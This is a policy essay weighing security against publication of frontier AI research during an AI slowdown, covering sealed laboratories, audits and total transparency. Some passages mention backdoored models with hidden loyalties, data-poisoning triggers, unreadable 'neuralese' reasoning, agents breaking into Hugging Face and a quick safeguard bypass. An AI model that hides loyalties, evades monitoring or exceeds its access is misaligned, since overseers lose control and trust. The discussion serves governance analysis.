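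Most of these ratings concern weights or a company's overall security. Dean rated algorithmic secrets separately and thought they were so much less secure that a fairly amateur attempt to steal them might succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that many developers may already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, and in one example they label level 1 "current best practice". They relied on experts and published sources rather than inspections. A company at level 3 for weights would probably be at level 1 or 2 for algorithms, but nobody has published a direct measurement.

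Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, are more pessimistic. After interviewing more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading laboratories, they concluded that the Chinese government has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Two reasons not to treat this finding as established are that many of their sources are anonymous and that it supports their call for stronger government involvement. They also report that most of the laboratories had improved their security somewhat since an earlier investigation.

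### Two designs for closed laboratories

The AI Futures Project's transparency plan includes two designs in which declared projects keep developing AI without publishing everything they learn. In both, ordinary customers can still use the finished models.

The AI Futures Project calls filtered release "filtered transparency". American and Chinese auditors work inside the guarded site and can see enough to check compliance. Any information may enter, and model weights may leave for separate data centres that run the models for customers. Auditors may send out reports on the models' abilities and safety once both sides have approved and redacted them. Researchers may also come and go.

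How much this design hides depends on how much the censors redact. If they remove very little, the public learns almost as much as it would from full publication. Removing nearly everything keeps the reports from revealing much, but the researchers still know the algorithms, and the AI Futures Project expects algorithms to leak mainly through people.

If Dean's figures are right, it would be hard to staff such a site without a spy. He assumes that about 0.5% of employees with access to important secrets are compromised, which he considers roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and that the share rises to 1% in 2026. If each employee's risk is independent, a group of 200 has a 63% chance of including at least one compromised person at the lower rate and an 87% chance at the higher one. Even at the lower rate, a laboratory would have to limit access to about ten people to have a 95%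 chance that none of them is compromised. Good screening would lower the rate, but a determined intelligence service would concentrate on the few people who still had access.

The stricter design, which the AI Futures Project calls algorithmic security, deals with this by sealing the laboratory. Researchers and auditors stay on site and may not send any information out. Even redacted reports are too risky, because someone could hide other information in them. Only the weights leave, and they go to the data centres that serve customers, which would also need strong protection.

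The AI Futures Project doubts that even this would work, mainly because people can often memorize algorithmic progress. It rates the sealed design's protection of algorithms at level 5 as "maybe" and the filtered design's as partial, and it guesses leak fractions of 14% and 47%, respectively. It would therefore rather stop people from discovering new secrets than rely on guarding them.

Governments would also have to decide when the residents could go home. A researcher who left after three years on site would take three years of methods with them, unless the laboratory first cut off their access to new work. If researchers had to wait a year between losing access and leaving, their newest information would be a year old when they left. That delay would be useful, but they would spend the year confined and unable to do their jobs. Few would volunteer, and a government that forced them to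 stay would be imprisoning people who had committed no crime.

### Recruitment and compartments

Strict security would make researchers harder to hire. Many could find well-paid work elsewhere without giving up travel or moving their families to a guarded site. According to Harris and Harris, a large fraction of the frontier researchers in American laboratories are Chinese nationals. RAND's requirement for a single national clearance system would exclude most of them from American sites at level 5, and some might take their knowledge to China. Suspicion based on nationality could also drive away innocent people.

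A company that accepts these drawbacks alone may fall behind its competitors. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders knew about the danger of espionage but did not care, because stronger security would slow them down and the government would barely punish them for a theft. He stressed that this was a guess. If his account is right, a rule that applied to every laboratory would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, but it would still hinder research.

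That burden comes largely from compartments, which limit each researcher to part of what the laboratory knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who selects training data and needs to know how a colleague's new training recipe depends on that data. In a laboratory without compartments, the colleague sends the whole recipe to a discussion channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, Chen asks her manager, who gets a summary from the other team. At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without the sensitive details, and software records the transfer.

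By level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who do not see the technical content. Two researchers in the other compartment write an answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device. If the answer leaves out the detail she needed, she has to start again. She also cannot ask about a connection that neither team has noticed. This problem may have slowed GCHQ's progress on public-key encryption.

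Slower work is partly welcome under an agreement meant to slow AI, but compartments would also slow safety research, which may need information from several teams at once. Someone checking a safety case might need to know the model's architecture, its training data and how its developers rewarded it, and few people could see all three under level 5 rules.

The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security was expensive and that weaker security would not stop a capable state. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the cost. Only one of the 20 experts listed AI research as a specialty, so RAND's report is a better guide to what security requires than to how much research it would prevent.

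### Power inside, trust outside

Keeping secrets also gives more power to the few people who know them. In Dean's forecast, AI systems take over much of the research, and the leading American company cuts the number of employees with access to its latest methods from about 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100. These cuts would make spying harder but leave fewer people who could notice if the company's leaders trained a model to be secretly loyal to them. IAPS's *AI Integrity* calls such hidden modifications a threat to integrity and argues that security work has neglected them relative to confidentiality.

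Insiders who notice wrongdoing need to be able to report it. RAND includes protected channels for whistleblowers at level 2, but its higher levels add monitoring of staff, reviews of their publications and rules on their personal relationships. Managers could use those powers to find critics as well as spies. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were already trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris favour much tighter security, but they also want checks similar to the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can control superintelligence alone.

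Auditors might provide such a check, but they could overlook abuses they sympathise with. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a shared political bias into their models while the government's auditors, who have the same politics, let it pass. Chinese auditors might catch the bias, but they might also be occupied with other matters.

Outsiders would have trouble judging the auditors' work. If reports were filtered, readers could not tell whether a deleted paragraph described a valuable algorithm or an embarrassing test result. Outsiders could not question auditors at a sealed site at all, and those auditors would live for long periods with the people they supervised and could come to share their views. The site could announce whether each model was safe, since a yes or no would reveal almost nothing about the algorithm, but outsiders could not check the reasoning.

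They could still test the finished model, because both designs keep it available to customers. Testing would expose some failures, but it would be much less useful against a model that behaved well during tests and badly later. That is one reason to examine how developers trained the model.

### The case for partial secrecy

Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find worthwhile improvements at every level, though they take no position on which methods deserve protection. They expect levels 1 and 2 to cause little disruption and compare level 3 with what security-conscious defence contractors already do. These measures could keep methods from private groups and from states with weak intelligence services, even if a major power still obtained them.

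Level 4 might discourage some major powers too. By RAND's definitions, a leading state can carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop, but it reserves level 5 operations for a handful of targets. To steal algorithms from a laboratory at level 4, the state would have to use one of those few level 5 operations. A government with a large covert AI project would probably do so, but one with a passing interest in AI might not.

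Even a delay of months can hinder a covert project. If efficiency triples each year and every method arrives six months late, a project that does no research of its own will always have algorithms 1.7 times less efficient than without the delay. For a project with 500,000 chips, this is equivalent to losing about 210,000 of them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that one method may give an advantage for only weeks before someone else finds it, while others stay valuable for years. A laboratory that keeps a short-lived method secret for six months may have protected it for its whole useful life. If a better method then replaces it, the covert project also has to wait for the replacement.

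This argument is weaker under an agreement that succeeds in slowing research. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the same project loses the equivalent of about 92,000 chips from a six-month delay. Methods would also stay useful for longer, so laboratories would have to keep them secret for longer. Partial secrecy is therefore most useful when discovery is fast, which is also when the declared projects most need outside scrutiny.

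Whatever the pace of research, secrecy has the advantage that, unlike publication, it can be reversed. Governments could therefore hold back an unfamiliar method for a few months while specialists study it. If the method proved dangerous, they could not expect to improvise much stronger protection, because the buildings, clearances and separate suppliers needed for security level 5 could take years to arrange. A government that wanted sealed laboratories as a fallback would have to start building them before it knew whether it would need them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level.

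## The case for publishing AI research during a slowdown

The AI Futures Project favors total research transparency, a policy under which anyone could see nearly everything that a frontier AI researcher can see, as soon as the researcher can see it. The team accepts that many new methods would reach covert projects. In return, it expects outsiders to catch mistakes that companies and regulators would miss.

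### How total research transparency would work

Companies would run two kinds of large data centre. Inference data centres would serve customers, using only finished models from an approved list. Customers could send any request, but only the models' answers could leave, which would protect the weights. Research data centres would handle training and experiments. Inspectors would watch these more closely, because someone could start an intelligence explosion there.

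Technology companies would still own and operate the research centres. Several companies would share one guarded campus, where American and Chinese auditors would use their own monitoring devices to make sure that each company logged its activity in three databases.

| Database | Contents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden internal | Model weights, the numbers a model computes as it runs, some datasets and some training settings | Nobody, including the company's own researchers |
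| Open internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI models | Researchers inside the guarded site |
| Public | Everything that enters or leaves the site, including outsiders' queries and the answers | Everyone |

Outsiders would have to request anything they wanted from the open internal database. Only about one megabyte a second could leave the site, so the operators would auction that capacity. Whatever the winning bidder took out would also go into the public database, free for everyone.

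Descriptions of methods are short, so nearly all of them would become public immediately, but the logs are much longer. An AI system that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bytes a second, so 5,000 of them would use up the whole allowance. Outsiders could therefore read only part of a large project's logs. For the rest, they could ask an AI model inside the site to search the database and write a short report, but they would have to trust that model. An older model that people had tested for years would be a safer choice than the model under investigation.

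Outsiders could also buy compute inside the research centres, with the same access as the companies' researchers. They could run experiments on half-trained models or watch a model's error fall during training. A covert project might use a front company to pay for an experiment too large for its own site. The public database would list the experiment without revealing that the covert project was behind it.

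Ordinary customers, such as people using AI for legal or medical work, would keep their privacy. They could choose a service that kept no records, though the strictest privacy would apply only to models behind the frontier. Operators would log work that is more dangerous, such as building robots, building chips, and doing research relevant to engineered pandemics. Guards would carry these logs to the research centres for safety researchers to study.

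The design relies on models learning only in the research centres. Oza, a forum contributor, thinks it suits the way companies now build AI, training a few large networks and serving each one to many users. If future models kept learning separately as they worked, some training would move to the inference centres, outside the research logs. Oza expects today's hardware to discourage this, because it runs most efficiently when many users share a model.

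### Outside checks on safety cases

The team's main argument is that regulators would have to make difficult technical decisions. They would need a schedule of which AI abilities were too dangerous to develop yet, and would have to decide whether to allow, for instance, a new architecture that learned from less data but was easier to inspect.

If the research is secret, the only experts with current information work for the companies that officials are trying to regulate. Sharing it with rival companies and selected academics would help, since a company has good reason to report a competitor's recklessness. But all the companies have an interest in light regulation, and flaws in a safety case are more likely to be missed if only a few people can read it. If the research is public, anyone can analyse the risks, and a court can compare a regulator's decision with the evidence.

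Publication would not guarantee good regulation. Companies could pay for favourable analyses, and officials would have to find the sound ones among a great many. The argument requires only that somebody competent and independent finds the serious errors and that officials listen. Getting officials to listen may be harder, since a government that does not want to act can ignore a public warning.

Recent American experience is a reason not to rely on official auditors alone. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a government testing centre that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some hope closer ties to the president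 will bring it more money and influence, but critics fear officials will alter or suppress its findings.

Some official standards are also secret. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the NSA decide which models cross the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that publishing the test could show adversaries which attacks the government can detect, but objects that academics, journalists and smaller companies cannot learn what the threshold is or whether the agency applies it consistently. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy requested the government's secret rules for evaluating frontier models, then sued for them. The group received 132 pages that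 revealed only a little.

### What METR could ask

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to inform the public about companies that keep their research private. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI, instead of assessing one model at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process, described its limits two months later.

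*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's staff had to plan their argument about risk before they saw the evidence, then write questions that were obviously relevant to that argument. They could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese", internal numbers that people cannot read, and all four companies said theirs did not. But they could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything surprising. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

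Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before the companies sent them. The companies could also redact any information they had shared, so for months only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the material. When the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. In another exercise, a single METR employee tested a company's defences for three weeks and could not tell his manager how it was going.

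This is one participant's account, and nobody has repeated the assessment with open records. But Cotra's job is to develop this kind of limited access, so she had little professional reason to call it inferior. The new considerations also support the AI Futures Project's claim that a small group of experts will miss things, although Cotra does not say whether any of these considerations changed METR's conclusions.

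### More alignment researchers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The AI Futures Project estimates that only a small fraction of the people with the right expertise can study the newest models and the evidence about them. Total research transparency would let the rest of these experts run experiments and build on results that companies now keep private.

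This benefit would probably be largest early in the slowdown. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that even a decade of research by humans alone would probably not solve alignment. He is more hopeful about a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed. A few thousand more people would add little to that workforce's output, but they could still help judge whether the AI researchers were trustworthy. This matters because Kokotajlo fears systems that hide their faults until it is too late to correct them.

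The same access would help people who want to make AI more capable. Some of them would publish methods that regulators then had to ban, so the benefit depends partly on how well regulators control how people use the research centres.

### Less reason to race

The AI Futures Project also expects publication to make companies compete less for secret methods. Its example is neuralese, in which models reason without using words. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in words so that people can monitor the reasoning. But each company has a reason to investigate neuralese in case a rival uses it first. If all research were public, each company could see whether its rivals were investigating it, and would gain little from doing so alone.

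Under filtered release, a company could profit from a method because its competitors would still not see it. The company would also have a reason to persuade the auditors that neuralese was safer than it seemed.

A critic on the forum where the team discussed its plan argues that openness has usually sped up research. Most AI advances so far, including the transformer, came from people who published their ideas. This is good evidence that publication does not stop discovery, but weaker evidence about companies that now spend heavily on research because they expect to keep the results to themselves.

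Publication would not remove the incentive entirely. A company with far more chips than its rivals would still benefit most from an advance that helps more at larger scale, even if everyone could read about it. The policy would therefore reduce racing most between companies with similar amounts of hardware.

### Violations, power and hidden loyalties

Publication would make it harder to break the rules inside a declared data centre. A company that planned an illegal training run could study the habits of a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict every analysis that the public might run on its logs. Cotra adds that the rules would not have to cover every special case. For example, several companies say that they avoid putting too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning. "Too much" is hard to define in advance, but outsiders who could see the training could object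 when a company clearly violated the spirit of the promise.

Competitors' researchers would have the expertise and motive to find violations, but they might also raise false alarms to delay a rival. No one could find a covert project by reviewing logs, because it would not submit any.

The team also argues that publication would spread power. If companies in many countries could use the best algorithms, no single company or government would control all the most capable AI. Competition would push companies to give their customers what they wanted, including reliable control over the models. But the largest companies would still own most of the chips, and each company would keep its weights secret, so the team also relies on the slowdown to give others time to catch up.

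A model with a hidden loyalty to its developers might work normally for years and then help them seize power in a crisis. If the record of its training were public, outsiders could look for any steps that produced such a loyalty. The AI Futures Project thinks this would practically eliminate the danger.

That claim is too strong, because some of the training data would stay in the database that nobody can read. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could make models of several sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. A loyalty is a much more complicated behavior, but the result suggests that somebody could hide harmful training data in a small part of a dataset. Approved software could search the hidden data for such material, though outsiders would have to trust the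 software.

### Poor regulation or covert projects

Anyone choosing how much to publish has to compare the danger of covert projects with the danger of poor regulation. The AI Futures Project thinks poor regulation is the greater danger, but some of its estimates show how that judgment could change.

The team puts the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%. If filtered release cut this to 5%, and half of such projects would end in catastrophe, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. Publication would be better if it improved regulation enough to reduce the risk by more than that. Kokotajlo puts the total risk of catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, so an effect of that size is plausible. But nobody has measured how much public scrutiny would improve AI regulation, and the 5% and the one-half are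 only illustrations.

The comparison would favour secrecy if inspectors had missed millions of chips, or if researchers seemed close to a new kind of AI that needed very little compute. Better evidence that a sealed laboratory could keep its methods secret would also favour secrecy. Evidence that governments ignored outside criticism would too, because publication would then help covert projects without improving regulation.

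The forum critic wants to restrict advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, with criminal penalties for disclosing it, and doubts that better public information would help much. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, and that restricting speech is generally bad. He was still open to them if there was enough political will and a way to limit the harm.

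The critic answered that plenty of people understood the danger 20 years ago, and that new research would not persuade those who still dismiss it. The critic put the probability of human extinction or the loss of real human control at 98% if the leading companies continue roughly as they have. The critic therefore preferred a ban on creating new models, but admitted that Kokotajlo's argument becomes more persuasive if governments never agree to one.

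They disagree mainly about whether careful regulation can make frontier research safe. If it can, regulators need good information to tell safe projects from dangerous ones. If nearly every project is too dangerous, that information matters much less, and the critic's restrictions have the advantage of slowing everyone down.

### What governments could not undo

One commenter pointed out that total research transparency is almost the opposite of the stronger security that other experts recommend. Since there are plausible arguments for both, the commenter favoured policies that governments could later change. Governments cannot recall a method once they have published it.

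Secrecy can also cause permanent harm, for example if a closed project releases a dangerous model that outsiders would have recognised as unsafe. Still, the objection is a good reason to begin with limited publication and expand it later.

Another commenter asked what would happen if the agreement collapsed after years of openness. Dozens of laboratories around the world might then be near superintelligence, instead of one or two American companies. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo said that if the agreement failed, the data centres built after it should be destroyed to return the race to roughly where it had been before.

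People would still know how to build better algorithms after data centres were destroyed. If algorithms improved at half their historical pace for ten years, each surviving chip could do the work of about 240 chips using the original methods. Sealed laboratories would have the same improvements, but fewer groups would know about them. The AI Futures Project could reduce this problem by relying even more on chips rather than algorithms for progress, but that would increase the stock of compute that Davidson considers dangerous.

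Public records might also discourage useful safety research. A company might avoid testing its models for deception if the results would be public, or it might run tests that look reassuring but reveal little ("safety theater"). Outsiders could buy compute and run the missing tests themselves, although the company's staff might know better where to look.

*METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, a summary of a preliminary note by METR, acknowledges that disclosure could encourage developers not to look for risks. Sharing information only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, which the note includes among its options, has the same problem. A rule requiring every company to run certain tests would address the problem more directly.

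### Who would resist

The leading companies would probably oppose total research transparency because their unpublished methods are among their most valuable assets. Cotra points out that the United States would also have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects governments to settle for a more limited system based on outside audits. Semafor's *View* likens the international cooperation in Plan A to a fairy tale. Plan A itself puts the chance that anything like the plan happens at only 5–20%.

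A country's view of openness may depend on whether it is ahead. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argues that releasing model weights makes sense for a country that is behind, as long as the models are not yet dangerous, and predicts that China will become more cautious once its models have advanced cyber abilities. Governments would probably treat publishing research in much the same way. An agreement to publish might therefore be easiest to reach when the leading projects are close together, because none would have much of an advantage to give up.

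### Delayed publication

Governments could let companies keep each new method secret for a fixed time and then require them to publish it. A one-year delay would set a covert project back by up to a year if the project did no research of its own. But if the same delay applied to safety cases, outsiders could not check a model until it had been in use for up to a year.

A better rule would base the publication deadline on how a company used the method. The company could keep a new method secret during small experiments, but would have to publish it before using the resulting model for anything else, including its own AI research. If internal research were exempt, a company could avoid publishing by keeping its best model for its own staff, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with that kind of internal use.

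Someone would also need the power to extend the delay for especially dangerous methods. Officials could abuse that power to hide embarrassing results, so an independent court or panel would have to review each extension. The reviewers would see the secret material, but they could be far fewer in number than AI researchers.

### Access for vetted outsiders

Some companies already let selected outsiders examine private information. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices in August 2026. According to *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they analysed about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. They had agreed in advance to answer seven questions. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

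The researchers had better access than METR had for its Frontier Risk Report, because they could read what the agents had written instead of relying on a company's answers. But the group was drawn from a small circle. Cotra was one of the three, and another, Ryan Greenblatt, is a co-author of AI 2040. Experts who know one another well may overlook the same problems.

AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in January 2026, has tested another arrangement with Google. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluator's test questions, so it could not prepare its model for them. AVERI argues that credible audits also need deep, secure access to private information. From 2028, an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. Transformer's *The best AI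 bill yet may not get far* describes a draft federal bill that provides for independent verification organisations.

Even skilled auditors can run out of time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

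The choice of auditors also matters. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the American government may let leading AI companies set up their own organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation would understand the technology but have the conflict of interest that publication is supposed to overcome.

Vetted access would help a private group's covert project less than publication would, because the group could not read the auditors' evidence. It would be less effective against a covert project run by a signatory government, whose own experts would be among the auditors. It would also exclude people whose expertise nobody had expected to need, such as a mathematician who might notice an error in a proof that a safety case relied on.

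### Where safety and capability research overlap

The same research often makes AI both safer and more capable, so it is hard to publish safety research while restricting capabilities research.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights.

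Reinforcement learning from human feedback made language models follow instructions much better and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. If reviewers had approved it for publication as safety research, they would also have given every developer a way to build a more useful model, but keeping it secret would have made it harder for outside researchers to study its faults, such as its tendency to produce models that flatter their users.

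Research into how models work can have the same effect. In 2022 Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Later that year, a task based on induction heads helped the designers of H3, a competitor to the transformer, find out what their architecture lacked.

A complete safety case has the same problem. To check developers' claim that a model cannot hide its reasoning, outsiders need to know how its architecture and training make the reasoning visible. Those details could also help a covert project build a similar model.

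Governments that restrict algorithms could still allow other information to be published. Accident reports and tests of a finished model's behaviour usually reveal little about how to train a better one. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. A company could report how much of its research is done by AI without describing the methods the AI discovers. The public could learn from such figures that progress was speeding up, but would need more information to check a safety case.

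### Openness without a slowdown

Some people support more openness without wanting a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI would outweigh the downsides, but they still recommend that companies tell the government and the public more about automated AI research. They chose measures that would have only small downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if such research never became dangerous.

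Many scientists value openness for more general reasons. In *Five problems with doing research in the open*, for example, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2008) calls himself an advocate of "extreme openness" and argues that scientists should share far more of their ideas and data online, although he also discusses the difficulties.

Other researchers can find mistakes in machine learning studies much more easily when they have the original data and code. One such mistake is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training and makes the model look more accurate than it is. A 2023 survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton found reports of data leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers.

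Checking published work can also improve it. In 2019 researchers at Facebook repeated Google's training of BERT, an early language model, and found that Google had stopped training too soon. They trained a similar model for longer on more data and got better results. Most scientists would see this as a benefit of open research, but regulators enforcing an agreement to slow AI might have counted it as forbidden capability research.

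In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and doubt that superintelligence will suddenly escape human control. They argue that restrictions meant to stop the spread of AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate it in a few companies, whose failures could then affect everyone. They would rather strengthen society's defences, such as computer security, against misuse and accidents. This would not require any restrictions on research.
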